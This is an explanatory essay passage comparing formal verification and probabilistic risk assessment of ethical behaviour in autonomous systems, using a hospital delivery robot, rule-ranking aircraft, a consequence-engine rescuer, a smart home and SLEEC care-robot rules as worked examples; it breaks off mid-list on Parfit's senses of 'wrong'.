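# Risk, uncertainty and the formal verification of ethical behaviour in autonomous systems

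## What do risk assessment and ethical verification each establish?

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system, or its program, satisfies a precisely stated property. Probabilistic risk assessment lists what can go wrong with a system and estimates how likely each mishap is and how bad its consequences would be. Both are now used on autonomous systems, which are machines or programs, such as driverless cars and care robots, that choose actions without a person deciding each one. Researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with building moral considerations into such machines, have used formal verification to prove that a machine follows a stated ethical rule. Risk analysts have begun to estimate how the software of such machines contributes to accidents. The proof and the estimate establish different things, and a hospital or regulator needs some care to work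 out what each one establishes.

A hypothetical robot carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward by one of two routes. On the short route, through a busy corridor, the medicine always arrives on time, but the robot has a 0.02 chance of bumping a patient on each trip. On the long route, the chance of a bump falls to 0.001, but the medicine has a 0.10 chance of arriving late. For simplicity, assume that a bump and a late delivery never happen on the same trip. Which route may the robot take?

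### Proof by exhaustive search

A verifier first writes a model of the system, here the robot. The model is a mathematical description that keeps only what matters to the question. It is often a finite-state machine, which lists the situations the system can be in and the moves between them. The verifier then states a property, usually in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). "The robot never bumps a patient" becomes G ¬bump, where ¬ means "not".

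Model checking is formal verification by search. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describes it as determining whether a property holds in every state of a specification. Sending the robot to the ward a thousand times tests only a thousand runs, whereas a model checker covers every run the model allows, including those nobody would think to try. If a run breaks the property, the checker can produce that run as a counterexample.

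In one of Luckcuck's cases, Webster and colleagues encoded the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air, which bind human pilots, and verified that the program making a pilotless aircraft's decisions always obeys them. Such exhaustive checking has a limit, because the number of states can grow until no computer can search them all, a problem called state-space explosion. Theorem proving, in which a person and a program build up a proof in logical steps, can handle infinitely many states but requires more skill. Luckcuck cites Mitsch and colleagues, who proved that a ground rover would not collide with still or moving obstacles; the software did 85% of the proof steps by itself.

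A successful proof establishes less than it may seem to. Software engineers separate verification from validation. In an old informal version of the distinction, which Luckcuck repeats, verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" A robot can fully satisfy a bad specification. The model can also be wrong about the ward. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models and the world the "reality gap", and *Quest for correctness*, a set of RWTH Aachen lecture slides on model checking, includes the reminder that this sort of verification is "only as good as the model of the system". Luckcuck also points out that a check on the decision-making program assumes that the sensors feeding it are correct.

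### Duties in logic

To verify ethical behaviour, someone must first express ethics as properties that can be checked. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways of giving a machine ethics, both taken from Wallach, Allen and Smit. In the top-down approach, designers choose a set of ethical rules and build the decision procedure around them. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns to tell right from wrong without being guided by any single theory. The top-down approach is easier to verify because the rules are explicit and stay fixed once the machine is in use. In one system the paper describes, designers rank principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", external components identify which principles each available action would infringe, and the machine picks the least unethical action under the ranking. This scheme treats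 an action as either infringing a principle or not, so it is not obvious how to classify an action with a 0.02 chance of causing a bump.

Deontic logic is logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. In the traditional scheme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, a single operator is enough to define the rest. Let OB p mean "it is obligatory that p". Then:

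- p is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory: PE p = ¬OB ¬p
- p is impermissible, or forbidden, when its opposite is obligatory: IM p = OB ¬p

"Bumping a patient is forbidden" and "it is obligatory not to bump a patient" mean the same thing. The most widely studied system, standard deontic logic, adds that duties never conflict, so if p is obligatory, not-p is not obligatory. It leaves out the principle that whatever is obligatory happens, because agents sometimes violate their obligations.

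Logicians usually interpret these formulas with possible worlds. Relative to the actual world, at least one world is always acceptable, and p is obligatory when it holds in all the acceptable worlds. Oddly, this means that "No patient gets bumped" can be obligatory even if no action available to the robot guarantees it. Standard deontic logic requires only that nobody gets bumped in some acceptable world, and there is such a world, in which the robot avoids everyone by luck. The principle that "ought" implies "can", usually ascribed to Kant, would have to be added as a further assumption about what the robot is able to do, along with a view on whether a 98% chance of success counts as "can".

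### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Risk analysts begin with what might happen, whether or not anyone has forbidden it. The classic definition comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage, and the risk is the whole set of them:

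R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

For the robot's short route, the set has one member, (bump, 0.02, injury to a patient). For the long route, it has two: (bump, 0.001, injury to a patient) and (late medicine, 0.10, delayed treatment). Analysts sometimes use "risk" to mean only the probability that a system fails within a given time. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) notes this usage, but a quantitative analysis in her sense also computes the consequences.

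Kaplan and Garrick describe risk as probability *and* consequence rather than the familiar probability times consequence, because multiplying the two equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They argue that a single number can't describe a risk, and prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Where the damage comes in different kinds, such as loss of life and loss of property, the curve becomes a surface. The robot also faces two kinds of damage, bumps and lateness. Its long route is better for the first and worse for the second, so neither route is plainly riskier until somebody decides how to trade one against the other.

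A standard complaint against risk analysis is that its list of scenarios is always incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants, worried about accidents that the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability as they would for any scenario, starting from the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current textbook chapter, still teaches this approach. The estimate for "other" may be poor, but the category at least makes the gap explicit. An ordinary model check has no such category, and its search cannot reach an event that the model omits.

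Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. Risk, like probability in this sense, depends on what the observer knows. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have seen no risk in reaching for his mail, while anyone who knew about the snake would have seen a great deal. The robot's 0.02 might be a frequency from hospital records or an engineer's degree of belief about a corridor where no robot has yet run.

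The distinction matters more for software than for pumps and valves. UCLA's *Risk Assessment of Autonomous System Control Software* describes a project to apply probabilistic risk assessment, already used for nuclear, chemical, and oil and gas installations, to the control systems of autonomous vehicles and ships. Software faults are present from the start or introduced by an update, and they have the same effect in the same circumstances, so software does not age or fail at random. A probability of software failure therefore measures the analysts' uncertainty about the faults that remain after testing and verification.

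### Models with probabilities in them

Model checkers can handle chance too. The simplest model for the purpose is a Markov chain: a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each one to the next, which depend only on the present state. If P(s, s′) is the probability of going from state s to state s′, then the probabilities out of each state must add up to one:

Σ P(s, s′) = 1, summing over all s′

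The long route on its own is a small Markov chain. From the pharmacy, the robot goes to "bump" with probability 0.001, to "late" with probability 0.10, and to "delivered on time" with the remaining 0.899.

A Markov decision process adds a choice of actions. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) define it through a function δ, where δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Their example is a robot on a grid of six squares. In one state, choosing "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.4. For the hospital robot, δ(pharmacy, short)(bump) = 0.02 and δ(pharmacy, long)(bump) = 0.001.

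A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In its simplest form it is a function σ from states to actions, for example σ(pharmacy) = long. A policy can also depend on the path so far, and it can choose actions at random. Fixing the policy leaves no open choices, so every event in the model has a definite probability.

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a language for putting bounds on those probabilities. The formula

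P≤0.01 [F bump]

means that the probability of eventually bumping a patient is at most 0.01. Developers of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, give a gentler example in their teaching slides: if someone sends a message, it arrives within ten steps with probability at least 0.95.

Kwiatkowska and her co-authors distinguish between verifying such a formula, which means showing that the bound holds under *every* policy the model allows, and synthesis, which means finding *one* policy under which it holds. In practice the tool often computes the highest or lowest probability that any policy can achieve, most commonly by value iteration, which gets closer to the correct value with each round of calculation.

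Risk assessment and formal verification already overlap in probabilistic model checking. In their survey *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) report that engineers can use the method to assess safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure and underlie many technical standards. Researchers have also connected it with fault tree analysis, which risk assessors use to trace a failure back to combinations of smaller faults. In one early application, engineers used a model checker to test two airbag designs against the limit set by the relevant safety standards, and then identified the precise causes of the violations.

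### Four kinds of uncertainty

So far, the robot is uncertain only about the result of its action, which is called outcome uncertainty. It knows that it is in the corridor and how likely a patient is to step out of a doorway, but not whether one will. Markov decision processes describe this situation well.

State uncertainty is uncertainty about the machine's current situation. For example, a robot's vision system may misclassify a patient in a pale gown as a curtain, and the robot then does what would be correct if the patient were a curtain. Modellers represent this kind of uncertainty with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the machine must choose its actions based on limited observations of its surroundings.

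Model uncertainty is not knowing whether the model and its probabilities describe the world correctly. For example, the hospital may have measured the 0.001 at night, when the long route was empty. In their survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to uncertain, or robust, Markov models as a formal treatment of this uncertainty. One common form replaces each single probability with a range. Kaplan and Garrick proposed something similar in 1981, drawing a probability curve over the unknown frequency. Both methods help when the probabilities may be wrong, but they are little help when the model leaves something out, such as a corridor missing from the map.

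Moral uncertainty is not knowing, or not agreeing on, which moral theory or ranking of duties is right. Charisi and colleagues mention Armstrong's deliberately silly case, "Cake or Death", in which an agent is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. The problem is trivial for a person, but a machine without common sense lacks the answer unless someone builds it in. The hospital's version is harder because sensible people could disagree about whether a late dose wrongs a patient in the way a bump does, and about how much worse one is than the other. Better sensors and more trips would make the 0.001 estimate more accurate, but they would not settle that disagreement.

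### Checking the robot

The exceptionless rule, G ¬bump, fails on both routes, and for each one the checker can produce a run that ends in a bump. A route with one bump in a billion trips would also fail, because the rule is broken if any such run exists. The designer could satisfy the rule by letting the robot stay in the pharmacy, where it will bump nobody, but then no medicine arrives. Once the robot also has a duty to deliver, no policy satisfies both the rule and the duty.

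Under the bounded rule, P≤0.01 [F bump], the short route fails with a bump probability of 0.02 and the long route passes with 0.001. If the robot can choose either route, strict verification still fails because some policy takes the short one, but synthesis succeeds and can return a policy that takes the long one. Synthesis could also return a policy that picks the short route at random on 40% of trips. Its overall bump probability is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0086, which is within the limit, but patients in the busy corridor still face a 0.02 chance of a bump whenever the robot comes through. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the limit applies to the policy's overall probability or to each trip.

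Over a thousand trips, the short route would be expected to cause about 20 bumps, and the long route one bump and 100 late deliveries. The bound on bumps does not limit late deliveries. The hospital could add a second bound requiring the probability of late medicine to be at most 0.05, but then the long route fails too, and no random mixture of the two routes meets both limits. On these figures, the long route is preferable if a bump is as bad as ten late deliveries, and the short route is preferable if a bump is only as bad as two. Model checking cannot settle how to weigh bumps against late deliveries, or justify setting the first limit at 0.01 rather than 0.001.

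Risk assessment does not set the limit either. Kaplan and Garrick hold that a risk can be judged acceptable only by considering its costs and benefits and comparing it with the other options. By that standard, even the long route's 0.001 would be unacceptable if a third route delivered the medicine just as well with fewer bumps, and 0.02 might be acceptable if a patient needed the drug within a minute.

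Charisi and colleagues doubt that thinking in absolutes works any better for machines than for people, and the robot shows one reason why. If a hospital adopts the rule "never bump a patient", it cannot guarantee that the robot will follow the rule while doing its job. If it relies on the risk figures instead, it has a fair account of what the robot is likely to do, but the figures don't distinguish a forbidden outcome, such as a bump, from a merely unfortunate one, such as a delay.

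## What is proved when a machine's ethical choices are verified?

The hospital robot might bump a patient on either route, but it can still pick the better one, and a verifier can try to prove that it always does. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators, who did much of the early work on verifying machine ethics, sought to prove that a machine does something unethical only when its other options are no better. Such a proof is about the machine's choice and doesn't show that nobody will get hurt. In one of their models, the robot passed the ethical checks even though a person usually came to harm.

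### An aircraft that ranks its principles

The earliest system of this kind from Dennis, Fisher and colleagues was a decision-making program for an uncrewed aircraft. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* describes the prototype, and *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) presents the framework in a journal version. The program is a "rational agent", meaning it stores goals, plans for reaching them and beliefs about its situation. Ordinary control software flies the aircraft.

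In normal flight the agent uses plans that its designers have verified against the Rules of the Air and assume are ethical. Ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no suitable plan left, or has tried one without success. The agent then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the principles it risks breaching.

The designers rank breaches of the principles from least to most serious as damage to property, damage to the aircraft, harm to animals and harm to people. For each phase of flight, they translate the principles into concrete outcomes and number each outcome, with higher numbers for worse breaches. When the agent compares two plans, it prefers the one whose worst breach is less serious. If the worst breaches are equally serious, the agent works down the ranks and prefers the plan with fewer breaches at the first rank where the two differ. It never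 adds together breaches of different ranks, so no amount of property damage can outweigh harm to one person.

In one scenario the aircraft runs low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner offers three sites:

| Landing site | Breaches risked, with rank |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
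| Field with people in it | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The rank-5 breach rules out the field with people in it. The power lines and the road tie at rank 4, but the power lines are worse at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

For the proof, the researchers used a model checker called AJPF, which explores the runs of the agent program itself, so nobody has to write a separate model of the program. They chose a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn. If the intruder keeps coming, the planner proposes turning left, making an emergency landing or returning to base. The checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so that each plan might succeed or fail. For each of the four principles φ at stake, the researchers proved a property of this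 form:

G (the chosen plan breaches φ → every untried plan breaches φ or something at least as serious)

Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

The property compares only the "untried" plans available to the agent. When turning left fails, the agent returns to base, which risks a collision with another aircraft. This choice satisfies the property because the one remaining plan, the emergency landing, risks the same collision and other harms. If the planner overlooks an empty field, the aircraft lands on the road and the theorem remains true. Dennis and colleagues therefore claim that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Fisher similarly said in slides for a 2015 workshop that verifying a rational agent establishes what the system tries to do, and why, rather than what it does.

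The proof also assumes that the planner's labels are correct. The prototype had no general planner to test, because Dennis and colleagues hard-coded the plans and labels for each scenario. They also assumed that the designers know every context the aircraft can be in and that it is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, the agent may have no ranking between principles from one and principles from the other.

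The labels also leave out how likely or how severe a breach would be. Suppose the hospital gave its robot the same scheme and ranked bumps as worse than late deliveries. Both routes risk a bump, and the long route also risks a late delivery. The robot would therefore take the short route, even though a bump is twenty times as likely there. A model checker would still confirm that the robot had followed its ranking.

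The hospital could set the planner to ignore any risk below 0.01. The long route's label would then contain only "late delivery", and the robot would take that route instead. The ranking and the proof would stay the same. The robot's behaviour would change because the hospital chose how large a risk must be to appear in a label, and the proof does not cover that choice.

Researchers still use ranked yes-or-no principles. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes building them into the development of AI models from the start, and supplies a small program that counts breaches at each priority level, starting with the highest. In its example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life (priority 100) and lying would breach truthfulness (priority 50), so the program selects the lie but still records it as a breach. If two actions have identical breaches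 at every level, the program reports that the ethical model cannot decide between them, which is more transparent than breaking the tie arbitrarily.

Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their program, which works on propositions such as "this action violates autonomy", cannot establish that such a proposition correctly describes a real conversation. If another component classifies manipulation as harmless, the program may reach a decision that is formally correct but wrong.

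### Simulating the consequences

When an aircraft relies on a planner's labels, somebody has to work out the consequences of each plan. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory used a simulator to do this. Their "consequence engine" runs alongside a robot's normal controller, simulates each action the robot could take next, and sends the controller the ones with the least bad results. It also simulates other agents, so it can detect harm that the robot would allow as well as harm it would cause.

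In one scenario, a person is walking towards a hole. The robot should normally avoid collisions, but it may block the person's path if the person would otherwise fall. Winfield's group suggested scoring each outcome 0 if the person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot carries on as normal. Otherwise it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the person.

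The group tested this on e-pucks, which are small, simple robots. One acted as the rescuer and others as humans. The "humans" were programmed to swerve away from obstacles, so the rescuer could divert them by blocking their path. With one "human" in danger, the rescuer succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise, which "human" moved first and whether the rescuer had time to reach both.

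Trials like these measure outcomes directly but do not show what caused a failure. A rescuer that saves nobody may have chosen badly, or chosen well and arrived late. To examine the robot's choices separately, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine in a form that AJPF could check.

The rewritten engine works in two steps. First it simulates every available action and records the predicted outcomes for humans and for robots. Then it filters the actions. Let S(h, a) be the sum of the scores that action a is predicted to bring to actors of type h. From a set of actions A, the filter keeps

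{a ∈ A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, b) for every b ∈ A}

or in other words the actions with the lowest total for that type. The engine applies the filter for humans and then, to whatever remains, for robots. From the survivors, the robot's ordinary controller picks the action that brings it closest to its goal.

Because the engine filters actions by harm to humans before it considers harm to the robot, it can choose to destroy the robot to spare someone a bump. For example, it might have three options, with higher scores meaning greater harm: carrying on, so that the human falls (human 10, robot 0); blocking the human's path (human 4, robot 4); or a manoeuvre that warns the human off but tips the robot into the hole (human 0, robot 10). Blocking has the lowest total, 8 against 10 for each of the others, but the engine chooses the manoeuvre. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot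 express the view that a severe loss to the robot should sometimes outweigh a minor one to a human.

They then verified the engine without a robot or a hole, using four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible sets of outcomes for each action and 65,536 combinations in all, and AJPF explored every one. It proved, among other things, that the engine selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action is also predicted to do so.

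This result about the filter holds whatever the simulator predicts, even when the simulator is wrong, so it cannot show that anyone will be rescued.

### A proven rescue rule and a 72% chance of a fall

Dennis and colleagues also put the engine into a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The grid replaced the laboratory floor of Winfield's trials, because continuous space has infinitely many states. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot can move to any square in one step, but it travels in a straight line and falls in if the line crosses the hole.

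AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall, because in several situations the hole lay between the robot and the human who needed help. The researchers therefore tried a more modest property. They added two signals to the model, one for when a human is in danger and one for when the robot has a safe path to that human. With the brackets placed to fit their explanation, the property they proved for human 1 was:

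G ((danger(h1) ∧ path_to(h1)) → G ¬fallen(h1))

Each term describes what the robot believes. The proved property is that whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it can safely get there, it will never afterwards believe that human 1 has fallen in. The same was proved for human 2.

They then exported the model to PRISM to obtain probabilities. Human 1 never fell. Human 2 fell with probability 0.71875.

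Both results are correct. The theorem applies only to a human who is in danger *and* whom the robot can safely reach. In every run where human 2 falls, the robot therefore had no safe path while human 2 was in danger, so the run does not break the rule.

The robot's first move explains why they are so common. At the start nobody is next to the hole, so the engine predicts no harm to the humans from any safe move and leaves the choice to the controller. The controller always sends the robot to the square closest to the goal that it can safely reach, which is the far corner. The robot is already there by the time a human takes the step that reveals the danger. Whenever both humans step forward together, the hole lies between the robot and human 2. The robot can then reach only one of them, so it never has to choose which human to save.

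Dennis and colleagues point out that the outcome would have been different if the controller had picked at random among equally good squares. A deeper cause is that the engine simulates one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless move now will leave only bad options later. The robot therefore gets into trouble even though it takes one of the actions the engine rates best at each step.

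To verify a choice, it is enough to compare the options available at the time, but verifying an outcome requires following each run to its end and checking what happened to the people in it. Checking outcomes with PRISM revealed a hazard that the proofs about choice had not addressed. But a result about outcomes depends on a model of how the world behaves. The engine's filter works as proved however people move, whereas the figure of 0.71875 assumes that humans step forward with a probability of exactly one half and that the robot can cross the grid in a single step.

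The physical trials show how much those details matter. In the grid, at least one human always survives, and both survive with probability 0.28125. In the laboratory, at least one was rescued in about 58% of trials and both in about 9%. The laboratory "humans" advanced steadily, differing only in when and in what direction they set off, and the rescuer took time to travel. The grid's figures are therefore not estimates for the e-pucks. Such an estimate would need a model of the e-pucks' speed, noise and starting positions, and a later section discusses whether such a model is accurate.

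Most systems of this period simplified the problem of prediction further. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed working systems and found that their case studies either interpreted evidence in very simple ways or had an "oracle" supply the facts in a convenient form. One of these systems was Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which vetoes attacks that break the laws of war. Its designers explicitly assumed that a machine could tell targets apart accurately and measure its own uncertainty, despite the fog of war.

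Dennis and Fisher also doubt that simulation is enough on its own. A simulator can predict a collision quite well, but it will not be much use for predicting whether a robot's reminder undermines someone's autonomy or how private information will spread through a family. They add that the field did not understand how far a system should label its ethical considerations with the severity of an impact or the uncertainty of an outcome.

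### The smart home that would not evacuate

So far, verifiers have taken the ethical ranking as given and checked whether the machine follows it. But a ranking or a rule can be wrong, and the people who wrote it may not notice. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) report an example from their own work, in which a smart home refused to evacuate its residents from a fire.

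The house used the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and deals with actions that have both good and bad consequences. In their version, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
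5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones overall.

The designers supplied common-sense causal rules. If the house turns the lights on, the lights are on. If the lights are on or it is daytime, people can see. If they can see and the house attempts an evacuation, they leave. If they leave or there is no danger in the house, they are safe. The designers gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

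One night there is a fire. Turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation scores 10 − 1 = 9, which satisfies the fifth condition. But the residents need the lights to see their way out, and having the lights on counts as a bad consequence, by one point. The fourth condition forbids this plan because it uses a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The other three options fail the fifth condition, since attempting an evacuation in the dark achieves nothing, turning on the lights alone scores −1, and doing neither scores 0. On these figures, the principle does not permit any of the four options, even doing nothing.

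Dennis and Fisher trace the failure to the fourth condition, which they say they had not fully grasped. Their published model also breaks the second condition, because it lists "the lights are on" as an intended consequence of turning the lights on and gives that consequence a negative value. Finding a second problem in so small a model lends some support to their argument.

The software correctly applied the principle of double effect to the values and causal rules its designers gave it. The mistake was in those inputs, so a proof that the program correctly implements the principle would not have revealed it. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against a common proposal, which is to have stakeholders review and sign off an explicit list of values and priorities. The list for the smart home looked straightforward, and they think many people, particularly those without training in logic,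 would have signed it.

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties to check into two groups. Checking the first group shows whether the ethical reasoning is correctly implemented. For instance, one of their robots ranked its tasks by Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics. The model checker tried every combination of rankings for two or three tasks and proved that the robot picked a task that breached the third law only when every alternative breached the first or second. They note that this did not validate Asimov's laws as anyone's actual values.

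The second group tests whether the rules are the right ones, using scenarios where people already agree on the answer. For the smart home, the property was that the house always evacuates in a fire, day or night, whatever else is going on. For the aircraft, the scenario was an emergency landing with four possible sites, covering every combination of those sites being available. The property was that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. The difference between the first group and this one is close to the distinction between verification and validation. Like all validation by example, these tests can expose a bad rule only if somebody thinks of a scenario that reveals it.

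When the smart home system was first published, its developers could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. This bad effect then no longer helps anyone escape, so it isn't a means to anything. The fix works, but it also shows that whether the house is allowed to save its residents can depend on where an engineer assigns a value of −1.

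### Rules with exceptions

More recent work replaces the single ranking with a set of specific rules, each with its own exceptions, known as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers, lawyers, ethicists and users can write such rules together, check them and then verify a machine against them. Its example is a care robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

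A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, then do that, unless this condition holds, in which case do something else". In plain English, three of the care robot's rules are:

- R1: When it is mealtime, then tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- R2: When the smoke alarm sounds, then call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: When a person is on the floor, then call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

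R3 uses the person's assent as a proxy for respect for autonomy, which gives the robot something it can check. Nobody has to rank autonomy against safety in general, because the exception determines which takes priority in this kind of event.

Rules written by people with different expertise often interfere with each other, and software can detect this interference before anyone builds the robot. One tool translates the rules into a formal language that can express time, then compares them in pairs. It looks for conflicts, where no robot could always obey both rules, and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. For example, a rule to call emergency support within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant given R2.

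R2 and R3 conflict. If a person falls and does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, R2 requires a call by the third minute but R3 forbids one until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which always leaves the robot time to meet R2's deadline.

A second tool examines the whole rule set at once. It can detect rules that are insufficient, because they fail to prevent something stakeholders want to avoid, or over-restrictive, because they rule out something the robot is there to do. R3 turned out to be over-restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for help for somebody unconscious on the floor. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent.

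The correction is sensible, but the robot now has to determine whether a person is responsive. The paper suggests that it could ask "Are you okay?" and use a machine-learning system to recognise a reply. If that system mistakes a voice on the television for an answer, it will report a responsive person who has not assented. The rule then prohibits a call until a minute has passed, and does not require one after that. The checks on the rule set would not detect this mistake, because they treat "responsive" as a true-or-false condition whose value is available to the robot. This is an example of the state uncertainty described in the first section.

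Once the rules are consistent, the engineers can check the robot's design against them. In one case, a design let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The tool produced a counterexample in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and two more to obtain assent and call for help, which exceeds the four minutes R3 allows.

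This check covers the timing and order of events in the design. It deliberately leaves open how the robot finds out that someone is on the floor, since a robot might use its own camera or receive the information from elsewhere. Calinescu and colleagues list accurately inferring a user's surroundings and intentions among the unsolved engineering problems, and call for research to connect the rules with detailed simulations of the robot and its environment.

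### Enforcing the rules at run time

Checking a design before deployment requires a model that includes everything the robot might do. An alternative is to watch the robot as it works and step in when a rule applies. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, SLEEC@run.time, built for a robot that supports diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. A monitor converts sensor readings into conditions such as "the room is too warm". An enforcer uses these conditions to evaluate the rules and determine which obligations apply. The robot's own software then carries out those obligations ahead of its planned tasks.

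The researchers divide the robot's possible situations into three regions. In the "ethics-respectful" region, no rule is triggered. In the "ethics-critical" region, at least one rule is triggered, and the robot can correct the situation by fulfilling its obligations. In the "ethics-disregarding" region, the robot cannot return to acceptable behaviour, for instance because the rules don't cover the situation. The definition of the first region assumes that the rule set is complete. Without that assumption, the enforcer cannot distinguish an ethics-respectful situation from one the rules fail to cover, since no rule is triggered in either case.

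De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 cases with random combinations of conditions, after working out which obligations the rules should produce. The enforcer gave the expected answer in all 750. It responded in 76.1 milliseconds on average and within 93 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Further tests with 110 artificial rule sets showed that the component that evaluates the rules takes time roughly proportional to the square of the total number of clauses. For rule sets of the size researchers have published so far, that component's delay remained small.

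These results are good evidence that the enforcer applies its rules correctly and quickly, but they don't show how well the robot senses its surroundings, because the test program replaced the robot's perception and actuators and fed the conditions straight to the monitor. The researchers ran the tests on a small wheeled robot instead of an assistive one, partly so that a robot's own perception would not interfere with the simulated conditions. They also showed one rule working on a humanoid robot, although that prototype did not yet implement time limits.

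The tests also could not reveal a questionable rule, because the expected answers came from the same rules. Under one rule, if the patient is not exercising during a training session, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, with three exceptions in sequence. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to proceed. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

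In the formal version, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold. A patient who completes every repetition but gets hurt triggers none of them, so under the rule the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order deliberately, to avoid interrupting a patient who merely lacks motivation, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. That division is defensible, but Calinescu and colleagues describe a different convention for "unless", in which the outermost exception that holds determines the response. Under that convention, the same patient would get a nurse. Two teams could therefore each prove that their robot follows the rule as written, even though the two robots treat an injured patient differently.

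Evidence from physical robots suggests that the gap between conditions and reality occurs in practice. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, describes a project on a robotic arm for grasping debris in space. The engineers wrote 20 formal requirements and monitored them in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors caught faults that they had introduced on purpose. The trials also showed that some requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation did not match what the hardware could do. The report still lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems.

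Some conditions in the rehabilitation rules require a judgement that a better sensor could not replace. The room counts as too warm at 26 degrees or above, which is easy to measure. But another rule lets a patient in REM sleep stay asleep at mealtime unless the patient "is at risk of hypoglycemia", in which case the robot alerts a nurse. Risk is a matter of degree, and the enforcer receives only "true" or "false". Before then, someone has to choose the glucose level at which the answer changes, balancing the chance of a missed emergency against the nuisance of false alarms.

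## Does a duty depend on the facts or on what the machine knows?

Suppose the rehabilitation robot lets a patient sleep through a meal because her glucose sensor shows a normal reading, although her glucose is dangerously low. The robot also has access to a maintenance log, which shows that this sensor has read too high all week. The robot should have alerted a nurse if its duty depends on the facts, but it was right to let her sleep if its duty depends on what it believed. It should have distrusted the sensor if its duty depends on the evidence available to it.

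The proofs in the previous section showed that a machine chooses correctly given what it believes. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether a duty depends on the agent's beliefs or on the facts.

### Three senses of "wrong"

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, gave each standard its own sense of the word "wrong". In the definitions that The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* reproduces, an act is wrong

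- in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense, supposing the agent knew all the morally relevant facts;
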